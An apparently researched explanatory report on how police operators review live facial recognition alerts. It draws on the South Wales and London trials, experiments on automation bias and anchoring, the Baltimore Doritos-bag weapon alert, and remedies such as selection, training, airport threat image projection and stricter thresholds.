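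Participants in Carragher's study seemed to expect that they would overrule correct verdicts. They knew the software was right 95% of the time, but on average they predicted they would score 81.5% with its help. Only 12 of the 160 expected to do better than the software. Perhaps, as Wiczorek and Meyer suggested about alarm systems, people feel they should make some of the decisions themselves.

### What years of practice teach

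The passport staff in the candidate-list experiment had been in their jobs for between two months and 26 years. Their scores ranged from 20% to 85%, but length of service was unrelated to accuracy for both review staff and examiners. Their employer could therefore tell little about who was good at the work from how long they had been doing it.

One likely reason is that reviewers rarely find out when they are wrong. A passport officer who misses a fraud may never hear about it and can repeat the same mistake for 20 years. White and colleagues note that feedback improves face matching, and that the examiners may have benefited from discussing their decisions with other specialists.

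Experience could still help by making people more willing to disagree with a machine. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied this in pathology in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 professionals, 15 of whom had more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Participants first worked alone, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

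The experiment tested for automation bias and for *anchoring*, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have seen. Participants gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own earlier one (0.44 and 0.55). Someone who first answered 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would typically end up near 30%.

More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), and the average was 0.51. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, so people with more than 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five. People who had been more confident when working alone also relied on the AI slightly less.

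This shows that experienced people were harder to sway, but not that they were better at recognising bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that experienced people may also reject good advice. The estimate for newcomers is uncertain because only two participants had less than five years' experience.

The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But the practical question is often whether a sample contains at least 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. Participants changed their answer to that question to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 cases, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct answer in 38. Rosbach and colleagues count those 38, about 7% of all decisions, as automation bias. Some may have been ordinary inconsistency, which the study could not measure because nobody judged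 the images a second time without the AI.

There were 19 of these reversals in each condition, so the countdown did not make them more common. It did increase average reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54, and the reversals under time pressure were further from the truth.

Evidence from medicine is mixed, since years of experience did not reliably predict which of the 140 radiologists mentioned earlier would benefit from AI. It is also unclear whether the pathologists' independence would carry over to surveillance. Their years of judging tissue without AI gave them a basis for doubting it. An operator who has only reviewed alerts from accurate software lacks that basis, and long service could even make them complacent.

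### Seconds to decide

The experiment closest to an operator's working conditions is *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025). In it, 129 Americans saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants said whether they matched, then saw a verdict from simulated software that was right 92.3% of the time. They could change their answer but could not look at the faces again.

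| Viewing time | Correct alone | Correct after the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% |

People's own judgements were about five percentage points more accurate after ten seconds of viewing than after two. Seeing the software's verdict helped more than that at every viewing time, but people still did worse than the software alone. When the verdict was wrong, it reduced their accuracy by about 45% after two or five seconds and by 31% after ten. The study had only two pairs with a wrong verdict for each viewing time, too few to establish whether rushed people accept more errors.

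People in the study seemed barely able to tell good advice from bad. They switched answers about half the time when their first answer was wrong and the software was right, and about 40% of the time when the reverse was true. People who had called their first answer a guess were much more likely to switch than those who had felt certain.

An operator in a police van has some advantages over these participants. The two faces stay on the screen, and the operator can often take more than ten seconds before the person gets too far away. But the participants formed their own opinion before they saw the verdict, while the operator starts with an alert.

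The operator also never gets the kind of advice that would help most. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* reports a benefit that software can only provide by indicating that two faces belong to different people, and a live system sends no alert in that case.

Greater skill could still make a large difference, because false alerts are so rare. Suppose that three operators match the average scores of the students, examiners and super-recognisers on the difficult test of face pairs, where they lean neither way. Each then reviews London's 2,077 alerts from 2024–25 and considers a wrongful stop ten times as bad as a lost match. If they all use the criterion that minimises harm, the signal detection formulas give these results:

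| Operator's skill | Test score | d′ | False alerts rejected | True alerts rejected (of 2,067) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average student | 82% | 1.83 | 23% | 11 |
| Average examiner | 90% | 2.56 | 54% | 14 |
| Average super-recogniser | 97% | 3.76 | 86% | 7 |

The super-recogniser would stop almost four times as many false alerts as the student and dismiss fewer true ones. These figures are optimistic because real false alerts may be harder to judge than the test pairs. They also depend on the alert itself not influencing the operator, and on a super-recogniser who has just seen 200 correct alerts in a row examining the next one as carefully as a test question.

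## What have researchers seen police operators do with live alerts?

Face-matching tests leave out much of an operator's job, such as settling a disagreement with a colleague while the flagged person walks away. During Britain's first long trials of live facial recognition, Bethan Davies and Martin Innes observed this work at South Wales Police, and Pete Fussey observed it at the Metropolitan Police. The two groups worked separately, compared results after gathering most of their data, and published their combined findings in *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion* (Fussey, Davies and Innes).

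The South Wales researchers spent 35 hours at seven deployments in 2017 and 2018. Fussey spent more than 50 hours at six deployments in London in 2018 and 2019, and sat in on briefings, debriefings and planning meetings. In both studies, the researchers stayed close to the operators, usually in the van, talked to them at length and noted how they responded to alerts. In Wales, they also analysed the software's records and the operators' logbooks. In London, where there were far fewer alerts, they wrote down each outcome themselves and checked it with the police evaluation team. South Wales Police funded the Welsh study, and a public research council supported Fussey's work.

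### Thousands of alerts in South Wales

The table shows how many alerts the South Wales operators accepted, meaning that they judged the match credible.

| Event | Alerts | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Champions League final, Cardiff (four days) | 2,632 | 78 (3%) |
| Elvis festival, Porthcawl | 18 | 11 (61%) |
| Search for wanted people, October 2017 | 20 | 9 (45%) |
| Anthony Joshua boxing match | 60 | 5 (8%) |
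| Autumn rugby internationals (four dates) | 91 | 13 (14%) |
| Kasabian concert | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| Liam Gallagher concert | 6 | 6 (100%) |
| Search for wanted people, 21 December 2017 | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Police operation, 22 December 2017 | 3 | 3 (100%) |
| Royal visit | 0 | – |
| Six Nations rugby (three dates) | 48 | 22 (46%) |
| Stereophonics concert | 5 | 0 (0%) |

The Champions League final, in June 2017, produced nine-tenths of all the alerts. The force had set the threshold at 0.55, as the supplier recommended, and filled part of the watchlist with poor photographs from social media, surveillance operations and police in other countries. Some showed people smiling, squinting or tilting their heads. Davies, Innes and Dawson (2018) report in *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* that 15 people on the list accounted for more than a quarter of the alerts,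 or roughly 40 each. An operator who had already rejected the same photograph several times would have needed little skill to reject it again.

The force then switched to better photographs and raised the threshold, and it began using a new algorithm in the autumn. Operators accepted 80 of 268 alerts (30%) at the events after the final.

These figures record operators' judgments, which may have been wrong, and they are incomplete. Davies and colleagues' totals imply that 638 of the alerts at the final, about 24%, have no recorded decision. Some operators noted each decision and their reasons, while others left out the decision or wrote nothing. Operators may have rejected those 638 alerts or never looked at them. The evaluation's headline figure of 2,755 "false positives" must include several hundred such alerts.

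By the Six Nations matches in early 2018, the force had introduced new logbooks with space to record what happened after an alert. Operators accepted 22 alerts, ten of which had no clear outcome. Of the other 12, five led to arrests and seven proved false when officers stopped the person.

### Forty-two alerts in London

Fussey and colleagues give two slightly different sets of figures for London. Their table adds up to 43 alerts, of which operators accepted 27 and identity checks confirmed nine, but their text refers to 26 accepted alerts out of 42. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, list the alerts one by one and show that the difference is a repeat alert for somebody the police had already stopped that afternoon. Only the article's table counts the repeat, and the table below leaves it out. The software produced 46 alerts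 in all, but both sets of figures exclude three that came before the street officers were in position.

| Deployment | Alerts | Rejected | Accepted, person lost | Stopped, match wrong | Stopped, match right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, 28 June 2018 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, 26 July 2018 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
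| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| **Total** | **42** | **16** | **4** | **14** | **8** |

Police accepted 62% of the alerts and stopped 22 people, 14 of whom were not the person on the watchlist. The list was out of date, so one of the eight correct matches was someone the police no longer wanted.

Operators were meant to accept an alert if, "on the balance of probability", the two images showed the same person. If they had applied this standard accurately, more than half of the people stopped should have been correctly identified, but only 36% were. With 22 stops, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 57%, so chance could explain the shortfall, though it is not the most likely explanation.

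Nobody checked the identity of the people whose alerts the operators rejected. At most, the operators caught 16 of 30 false alerts, or 53%. This assumes that all 16 alerts they rejected were false and that the four people lost in the crowd were on the list.

### How the operators differed

The London operators accepted the first seven alerts, six of which turned out to be false. They first rejected an alert during the third deployment, when the software matched a passer-by with a much older woman. From that point on, they rejected 16 of 35 alerts.

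Fussey and Murray think operators became more confident in their own judgement as they gained experience. The change may also have had other causes, since the later deployments used much longer watchlists and took place elsewhere. The early briefings can't have encouraged officers to doubt the system. Officers were told never to treat an alert as proof of identity, but one briefing also described the system as "100% effective in spotting those uploaded" to it. Such claims became less common as the trial went on.

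In South Wales, one operator lost trust in the software during a single deployment. He was visibly frustrated that his van was getting no correct alerts while colleagues elsewhere in the city centre were finding and arresting people that day. He may have lost trust because of the results he saw rather than because he had a suspicious personality. If people adjust their trust with each success or failure they see, as in the drone experiment described earlier, two similar people will trust the same software differently when one happens to see more of its failures.

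Fussey and colleagues describe most of the London operators as habitually deferential and some as sceptical. Operators also disagreed about what counted as evidence. They generally compared features such as the eyes, nose, jawline and hairline, but some also considered the alleged offence, which has no bearing on whether two faces match.

Experience with other cameras could hinder operators. One officer who was used to CCTV zoomed out to see more of the street, and the extra faces overloaded the computer until it stopped detecting any. Most operators at the Champions League final had never used CCTV or other surveillance techniques. After four days in which the software was mostly wrong, all 31 who answered a questionnaire still said they felt confident about using it again.

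South Wales operators were trained to ignore the similarity score and judge the images for themselves. Many still paid attention to it, and some read it aloud, especially when it was high. In London, a high score tipped several decisions towards stopping someone. The Welsh logbooks from later events also show that operators accepted alerts more often when the scores were higher. This alone doesn't prove that the score swayed them, because faces with higher scores tend to look more alike.

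The operators who took notice of the score had reason to. Fussey and Murray list the scores for the 17 people whom officers stopped in Soho and Romford. All six people who scored 0.61 or more were correct matches, compared with two of the 11 who scored less. The sample is tiny, and the 0.61 cut-off was chosen after the results were known, but the score evidently carried information that the operators had missed in their own inspection. However, an operator who simply follows the score adds nothing to it, because a force could get the same result by raising the threshold.

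### Boredom and haste

Operators in both trials got bored, but for different reasons. At the Champions League final, they handled one low-scoring false alert after another. In London, they watched ordinary street scenes for hours, and at the second Stratford deployment the system raised one alert in ten hours.

That seems to have been the alert that Fussey and colleagues describe as coming late in the afternoon, after a day of inactivity. It matched a woman with someone listed for serious firearms offences, and the room became busy. Officers lost her in a shopping centre, found her again and established that she was the wrong person. Fussey and colleagues suggest that boredom may make operators more likely to accept an alert, because it gives them something to do. This is plausible, but the Stratford case is weak evidence for it, because operators at that stage of the trial were accepting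 every alert, however long they had waited. Fussey and Murray recommend measuring whether operators accept more alerts, and make more mistakes, after long quiet periods.

Haste had a clearer effect. At Stratford, the street officers stood beside or just behind the cameras, so a person who set off an alert would walk past them within seconds. Standing further away would have given the operators longer to think but made the person easier to lose. In Soho on 17 December, the radio and the tablet computers both failed as an alert came in. The officer judging the images leaned out of the van to try the radio again, then ran after the man, who had almost crossed Leicester Square. He turned out to be the wrong man, and when the team looked at the pictures again later, they saw that the man on the watchlist had moles and a different eye colour.

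Technical faults could also make careful review pointless. During the Champions League final, one researcher timed a 90-second delay between the camera detecting a face and the alert reaching the operator. By then, someone walking at an ordinary pace would have been about 125 metres away.

### When colleagues disagreed

Two operators usually worked in each van, but this often did not provide a second opinion, because one searched the crowd while the other described the person on the screen. In South Wales, one operator sometimes made most of the decisions, and civilian staff tended to leave the choice to police officers.

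Whenever operators in London disagreed about whether to stop someone, they decided to intervene, and by the last deployment this had become a policy. Operators in South Wales did not always intervene when they disagreed.

The London practice makes a team more lenient than either of its members. If two operators like B in the earlier example, who each accept 80% of true alerts and 36% of false ones, judge independently and one acceptance is enough, together they accept 96% of true alerts and 59% of false ones. The real increase would be smaller, because two people looking at the same pictures tend to make the same mistakes. But adding a second reviewer under this rule can only increase the number of wrongful stops.

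Sometimes officers acted before the operators had finished discussing the alert. In Soho on 18 December, one officer left the van to catch a man while a colleague was still studying the images and beginning to think the two faces were too far apart in age. The match was correct, and it was the only one confirmed that day. On other occasions, operators radioed a description to the street while they were still deciding. This gave them time to think without losing the person, but each time, officers went on to try to stop someone. Fussey and Murray call this pattern a "presumption to intervene".

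At Romford, street officers carried handheld devices that received the alerts at the same moment as the operators in the van. The police intended these devices partly as a second check, but street officers never rejected a match that the operators had accepted, and they often went after people whom the operators had decided to leave alone. At the second Romford deployment, street officers made the decisive choice in at least five cases. Two of the five people were on the watchlist, including one whom the operators had rejected as a match, and three were not. Fussey and Murray write that the operators had discarded all three of those alerts, though judging by their log, the operators seem in one case to have been too busy with the previous alert to pass the new one on. If the operators had had the final say, the police might have avoided three of that day's five wrongful stops but missed one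 wanted person.

One of the three was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street, where an identity check showed he was not the person on the list. The operators in the van also judged the match wasn't credible, but by then the officers had stopped him.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

A rejected alert also led to a police response at Kenwood High School in Maryland. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating a bag of Doritos outside the school after football practice. The school district uses software from the company Omnilert to search images from about 7,000 cameras for guns. The software flagged the bag as a possible weapon.

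According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, Omnilert's staff look at an alert before passing it to the schools. The district's safety staff then validate or cancel it, and they are supposed to call the police only if they validate it. According to the district's timeline, in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*, the alert went out at 7:04 that evening. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a safe-schools facilitator from the county police had examined it and cancelled it.

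At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed Allen and searched him, he told The Baltimore Banner. They found only the Doritos bag.

The safety staff correctly rejected the alert in about two minutes, as human review is supposed to work. This did not protect Allen because the alert had also gone to other people. Principals and other school staff received alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes" and had no role in deciding whether the alerts were true, but nothing prevented one of them from contacting an officer. The handheld devices at Romford had created the same weakness. Each additional recipient can set off a response, so a correct rejection works only if all of them know about it and respect it.

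Omnilert's staff had presumably passed the image on before the district's staff rejected it, so people at different stages seem to have disagreed about the same bag. The Baltimore Banner reported that the company and the district nevertheless said the technology had worked as intended. Their statement is defensible if the software's job is only to refer suspicious objects to people. A state investigation rejected the claim by Allen's family and others that the alert was racially biased, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

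In November 2026, four students sued the company, the county, school officials and police officers, alleging that police held all four at gunpoint. Griffith (2026) reports in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* that they also accuse school officials of using the software without "standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The timeline suggests that the district had a protocol, but that it did not bind everyone who received the alert.

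### Did the Cardiff operators do better?

Operators in the British trials accepted 3% of alerts in Cardiff and 62% in London, but the circumstances were very different. The gap therefore may not mean that review worked in Cardiff, with operators holding back many bad alerts, and failed in London, with operators deferring to the software.

Operators at the Champions League final could not have accepted most of their alerts, because hundreds arrived each day and the officers meant to make the stops were often away on other duties. The London operators saw an average of seven alerts a day and had a team waiting outside. Many of the South Wales alerts were probably also easier to reject than the London ones. At the boxing match, for example, the software matched one woman with nine different people, some of them men.

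The Six Nations matches are a fairer comparison, because operators there received a manageable number of alerts and recorded some of the results. If every alert they rejected was false, they let through between 24% and 44% of the false alerts, depending on what happened in the ten unclear cases. Under the same assumption, the London operators let through 47% to 53%. The South Wales operators therefore probably did filter better, but by much less than the difference in headline rates. They also used a higher threshold by then (0.59, compared with 0.55 in London), so the two groups were not judging equally difficult faces.

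The case against the London operators is stronger because most of the alerts that anyone checked were false, and officers learned this within minutes of each stop. Accepting nearly every alert can be sensible when nearly every alert is true, but that can't explain why these operators were lenient. They may have believed the briefings, or thought that the chance of catching a violent offender justified a brief stop. If so, they were using the review as a rough filter and relying on the stop to check the alert.

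Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* describes the presumption to intervene as a form of automation bias. That fits an officer who trusted the software more than his own eyes, but not an operator who correctly doubted a match and saw colleagues stop the person anyway. In such cases, the team's way of working overrode the operator's judgement, so a course on automation bias would not have fixed the problem.

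Fussey, who watched the London operators, later wrote in *Facial recognition* (2025) that human adjudication matters but that "its capabilities are easily overstated". He adds that people seldom have the ability or motivation to examine an AI system's output objectively. The trials support his warning, but review also did some good. Without the 16 rejections in London, officers would have tried to stop 16 more people, most of them probably misidentified.

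### When almost every alert is correct

Police can fairly reply that these trials used old software. When only one alert in 208 is false, as in London in 2024–25, even an operator who accepts every alert will cause few wrongful stops. That is a good answer to concerns about the public's overall risk, but the improvement comes from the software, and it doesn't show whether operators would catch the remaining mistakes.

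The trials give some reason for concern. The London operators wrongly accepted six alerts before they first rejected one. If operators learn scepticism from such mistakes, today's operators will learn it very slowly, because six false alerts would take about 125 deployments at London's recent rate. And if boredom does make operators welcome an alert, they now see few false alerts that could teach them to be wary.

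Better software could also help people concentrate. In South Wales, morale rose once false alerts became less frequent and operators could see a clear likeness in the ones they received. An operator who expects an alert to be worth looking at may look more carefully than one who has dismissed hundreds. But Davies and colleagues found that confidence in the system also rose, which could just as easily lead people to check less. Their observations don't show which effect is stronger, because the software they watched still made frequent mistakes.

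The most detailed published observations of facial recognition operators still come from these trials, which ended in 2019. More recent fieldwork has looked at ordinary CCTV. Piza and Moton (2023) systematically observed a control room for *Proactive monitoring and operator discretion* and concluded that its organisational culture, operators' individual characteristics and the type of area on screen may all affect whom operators watch. In Rotterdam, *Surveillance in Practice* (Heebels and van Aalst, 2020) found that operators interpret images collectively and that their informal habits strongly influence those interpretations. Both findings resemble what researchers saw in the British vans, where the outcome of an alert depended on who else was present and how the team usually settled doubts.

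Norris and Armstrong observed three CCTV control rooms for 600 hours in the 1990s, according to Statewatch's *CCTV in practice*. Fussey and colleagues cite their work as evidence that operators were bored and disengaged, and had wide freedom to choose whom to watch. Facial recognition takes away much of that freedom, because the software selects the face.

In 2021, Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens urged a parliamentary committee to require close monitoring of how far users defer to tools that are supposed only to advise them, including how often users reject the advice and in what circumstances. The circumstances matter because a simple count of rejections at Romford, during the London trial, would have included the van operators' doubts about the schoolboy as a success for human review.

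## What makes review more reliable across operators?

A police force can raise the share of false alerts its operators reject without making the operators more alike. Suppose a training course leads every operator to reject 20 more of every 100 false alerts. Fewer innocent people would be stopped, but a passer-by's chance of being stopped would still depend on who was on shift. Most experiments on remedies compare averages, so we often have to work out from other figures whether a remedy would narrow the gap between operators.

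### Hiring by test score

A police force could give applicants a face-matching test and hire the highest scorers. This should help, since super-recognisers and trained examiners do better than students on difficult pairs, but the people hired would still differ from one another much more than one might expect.

Hiring operators by test score mostly raises their average performance and does less to narrow the differences between them. If the force hires the top-scoring quarter of applicants, and both test scores and later performance judging alerts with the software follow bell curves, the effect depends on the correlation between the two, r. The average operator improves by 1.27r standard deviations, and the spread between operators shrinks to √(1 − 0.76r²) of what it would have been. The two face-matching experiments that compared people's scores with and without software imply an r of about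 0.6 and 0.37. At 0.6, the average rises by 0.76 standard deviations but the spread falls by only 15%. At 0.37, the average rises by 0.47 standard deviations and the spread falls by 5%. Even a perfect test would only halve the spread.

The force would also have to keep turning away three applicants for every one it hired. Marois, Lafond and Tremblay (2026) point out in *Gaze-aware support for security surveillance* that surveillance centres lose staff quickly, which makes careful selection hard to sustain.

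### Training and bad first impressions

Ameen, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Security Systems*, tested training on 30 people in Iowa, half of whom took a course in CCTV monitoring. Everyone then watched a 20-minute video of a crowd and pointed out abnormal behaviour. Two weeks later they repeated the task with software marking what it had detected.

Giving everyone the same software widened the gap between people who had taken the training course and those who had not. Without the software, trained people missed about 26 fewer incidents than untrained people and made 12 fewer mistakes. With it, they missed 29 fewer and made 19 fewer mistakes. The software helped both groups find more incidents, but it also led untrained people to make about nine more mistakes each, while the trained group's mistakes did not change significantly.

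Everyone did the unaided session first and seems to have watched the same video twice, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement. It doesn't explain the extra mistakes well, because only one group made them. Ameen and colleagues compare group averages, so their results don't show whether trained people became more alike.

That course taught general monitoring skills. Other training lets people see the system fail in the hope that they will check it afterwards, but they may simply come to distrust it. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, had people with technical backgrounds sort simulated cybersecurity alerts with the help of an AI tool. Participants who met misleading recommendations early on kept overriding the tool even after it became accurate. Those who saw it do well at first gradually came to accept whatever it recommended.

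This looks like a change in criterion, in the sense used earlier, but the evidence is weak. Malamas and Koutras describe their participants without saying how many there were. They also write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, which is hard to reconcile with a comparison between people who encountered early errors and people who didn't.

Baggage screeners seem to do better. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) gave 112 professional screeners 66 practice images before the main test, with feedback after each one. The practice included the software's errors at their usual rate. In the test, the screeners were far more likely to act on the software's correct alarms than on its wrong ones. The group that was best at dismissing wrong alarms saw them only on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image.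 A group whose wrong alarms were all on harmless bags had no such advantage. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the screeners in the better group learned to look for another item when an alarm seemed wrong.

Everyone in the experiment did the practice, so we can't tell how much of this came from it. But the experiment suggests a way to train facial recognition operators. They could practise on the errors their own software makes, such as matches between relatives or with a photograph taken ten years earlier, mixed with plenty of correct matches, and be told the answer after each one. Feedback is easy to provide in training, and it allowed Wiczorek and Meyer's students to benefit from a good alarm system. Training might also narrow the gap between poor operators and the rest if poor operators have more to learn, but none of these experiments measured that.

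### How airports test their screeners

The habits that make people stop checking develop on the job, after training ends. For decades, airports have dealt with this by testing screeners during their normal work. Their system, threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that screeners then see a message showing whether the threat was a test image. If they don't react in time, they see a message that they missed it. After correctly spotting a test image, they check the bag again without the added picture.

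A screener's score is the share of test images they catch. In the European Union, screeners who score below a set level must take extra training, and some airports tie rewards or penalties to the scores.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million test images that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. They measured the reliability of the screeners' scores, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression, but decisions with consequences for an individual call for at least 0.8, and preferably 0.9.

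Reliability grows with the number of test images. If a test has a reliability of r, a test k times as long has a reliability of

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises its reliability to 0.82. Buser and colleagues confirmed that the formula behind this estimate fitted data from an airport, then calculated how many images each screener would need to see in half a year.

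| Reliability | Images needed, first half-year | Images needed, eighth half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The average screener saw 345 images. By the eighth half-year, 82% of screeners saw too few images for a reliability of 0.8, and none saw enough for 0.9.

The requirement doubled because the screeners had become more alike. Average scores rose to around 90%, which left little room for screeners to differ, so luck accounted for more of the remaining differences. This is the only evidence among these remedies that a gap between operators closed. Years of testing and feedback might have brought the weaker screeners up to standard. But the airport had to replace only a tenth of its test images each year, so screeners may have learned to recognise the pictures. The airport's hiring or training could also have improved, and there was no comparison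 group working without test images.

Buser and colleagues checked the scores against 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners passed 79% of these tests. The odds of passing were nearly 50% higher for a screener whose score was one standard deviation above average, which would raise a 79% pass rate to about 85%. The scores therefore reflect, at least in part, how well screeners detect real items, though screeners did better on the test images than on the covert tests. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged that about a third of the test images looked artificial.

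A score based only on hits also overrates a screener who sends every second bag for a search, because that screener will catch most of the test images. The airport's system couldn't separate mistaken alarms from justified ones, such as those for bags with too much liquid, so Buser and colleagues could not calculate d′ or c. Some systems for checked baggage avoid this problem by showing complete prepared images, including harmless ones.

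### What test images do to the work

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the software added a fake threat to the X-ray images of 2.9% of bags, which made threats many times more common. This is partly meant to weaken the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare, and it should do so. In a simulated screening task, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found that changing the share of bags with threats shifted screeners' criterion, meaning how much evidence they needed before calling a bag a threat.

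A screener's score therefore describes how that person works when one bag in 35 appears to contain a threat. As long as the test images look real, the screener is just as ready to flag a real bomb, because they can't tell the two apart. If the images look artificial, screeners may learn to look for them specifically, and everyone's score will then overstate how well they detect real threats. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who sees threats only as test images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no test image.

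For live facial recognition, a useful test alert would show two lookalikes, a match that an attentive operator should reject. After the operator decided, the screen would reveal that the alert was a test. If some test alerts showed the same person twice, operators could also learn when they had wrongly rejected a true match, which they hardly ever find out at present.

But seeding test alerts would change how operators behave, and the formulas from earlier sections show by how much. Suppose an operator has a d′ of 2.56, the level of an average facial examiner, and considers a wrongful stop ten times as bad as a lost match. The operator works at all 203 of London's deployments in 2024–25, which produced ten false alerts and 2,067 true ones, and adjusts perfectly to the mix of alerts on the screen, including test alerts.

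| Lookalike test alerts | Real false alerts rejected (of 10) | True alerts rejected (of 2,067) | Time to see 100 test alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 14 | – |
| One in ten deployments | 7.0 | 44 | 5 years |
| One per deployment | 9.0 | 212 | 6 months |

One test alert per deployment would measure this operator within six months. It would also prevent between three and four wrongful stops a year, but let about 200 people on the watchlist walk past. This is worthwhile only if a wrongful stop is about 55 times as bad as a missed match. Real operators won't adjust perfectly, so the true effect would probably be smaller. But a force that used many test alerts would make its operator more suspicious of alerts, and so would no longer be measuring how the operator behaved before the tests.

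A seeded test at an airport takes a few seconds and a second look at the bag. In a police van, a test alert might arrive at the same moment as a real one. It would also have to appear only on the operator's screen. Alerts at Romford and at Kenwood High School went to several people at once, and a test that reached a street officer's handheld device could lead to a real stop.

### Alarms that screeners ignore

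Test images measure how well people find threats, but not how they respond to software alarms, which is closer to an operator's job. *Automation reliability, human-machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) tested this response with 122 airport screeners, who had to decide whether to believe simulated software that drew a red frame around anything that might be an explosive. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for research on security screening, gives the figures for the three versions of the software.

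| Software | Explosives it flagged | Harmless bags it flagged | Share of alarms that were true | Alarms screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of airports at the time | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The share of alarms that the screeners acted on was almost equal to the share that were true. *Human-automation interaction in a simulated cabin baggage screening task*, a conference presentation, describes this as probability matching. Matching would be harmless if the screeners acted only on the true alarms. They did act on true alarms more often than on false ones, but with the typical software they still dismissed about half of the true alarms for bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator and can look like a block of cheese.

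Huegli and colleagues propose that when fewer than half of the alarms are true, screeners should have clear instructions to send every flagged bag for a search. This removes the differences between operators on flagged bags, because they no longer decide which ones to search. Whether it is practical depends on how many bags the software flags. Searching a fifth of all bags would be impractical, but CASRA considers 5% manageable without extra staff.

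The 2025 experiment with 112 screeners led to the same advice for another reason. When the software put its red frame in the wrong place on a bag containing a knife, screeners missed about 8% more of the knives, which an automatic search would have found.

Police can't copy this remedy. A baggage search is quick and rarely upsets anyone, but the equivalent check on a face alert is to stop the person. If officers had to act on every alert, there would be no human review, and they would stop people because of false alerts.

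### Raising the threshold

The first two versions of the explosives software distinguished explosives from other things equally well, with a d′ of about 1.9, and differed only in threshold. The stricter threshold made alarms more believable and screeners more willing to act on them, but the software flagged 60% of explosives instead of 86%.

A police force that raises its threshold likewise gets fewer false alerts but gives operators reason to be more lenient with those that remain. Suppose the change halves London's false alerts from ten a year to five and, for simplicity, loses no true ones. An operator who handles ten alerts a shift would then see a false alert about every 41 shifts instead of every 21. With false alerts this rare, an operator with a d′ of 2.56 should become more lenient and reject 43% of them instead of 54%. Wrongful stops would fall from 4.6 a year to 2.8, compared with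 2.3 if the operator stayed as strict as before.

Even these figures overstate how well the operator would perform, because at the higher threshold the operator would face closer lookalikes and get almost no practice at rejecting them.

A stricter alert threshold still protects people regardless of who is on shift, which selection and training can't do. In the earlier example, operator A accepts 80% of false alerts and operator B accepts 36%. With ten false alerts a year, having A on duty instead of B means 4.4 more wrongful stops. If a stricter threshold cuts the false alerts to five, the difference falls to 2.2. The gap between the operators stays the same for anyone the software flags, but it flags fewer people.

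### Looking before seeing the score

If the software's similarity score sways operators, a police force could have them compare the two faces and record their own judgement before they see the score.

The face-matching experiments suggest that having operators judge a match before they see the software's verdict would help less than it seems to. In the time-pressure experiment, people judged each pair first, and they still abandoned about 40% of their correct answers when the software gave the opposite verdict. Hiding the score might do little on its own, since Carragher and Hancock found that adding a score to the verdict made no significant difference. An operator who sees two faces on the alert screen already knows that the software has matched them.

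The first judgement would be independent only if the force mixed in pairs that the software had not matched, so that operators could not infer a match from being shown a pair. This amounts to seeding and has the same drawbacks. The extra step would also take a few seconds while the person walked away.

Recording the first judgement would also let a force see how often each operator changed their mind after seeing the score, and in which direction. An operator who never changed their mind might be showing good independent judgement or might be ignoring useful information. The scores in the London trial helped to distinguish correct matches from wrong ones, so there is a case for showing operators the score after they record their first judgement.

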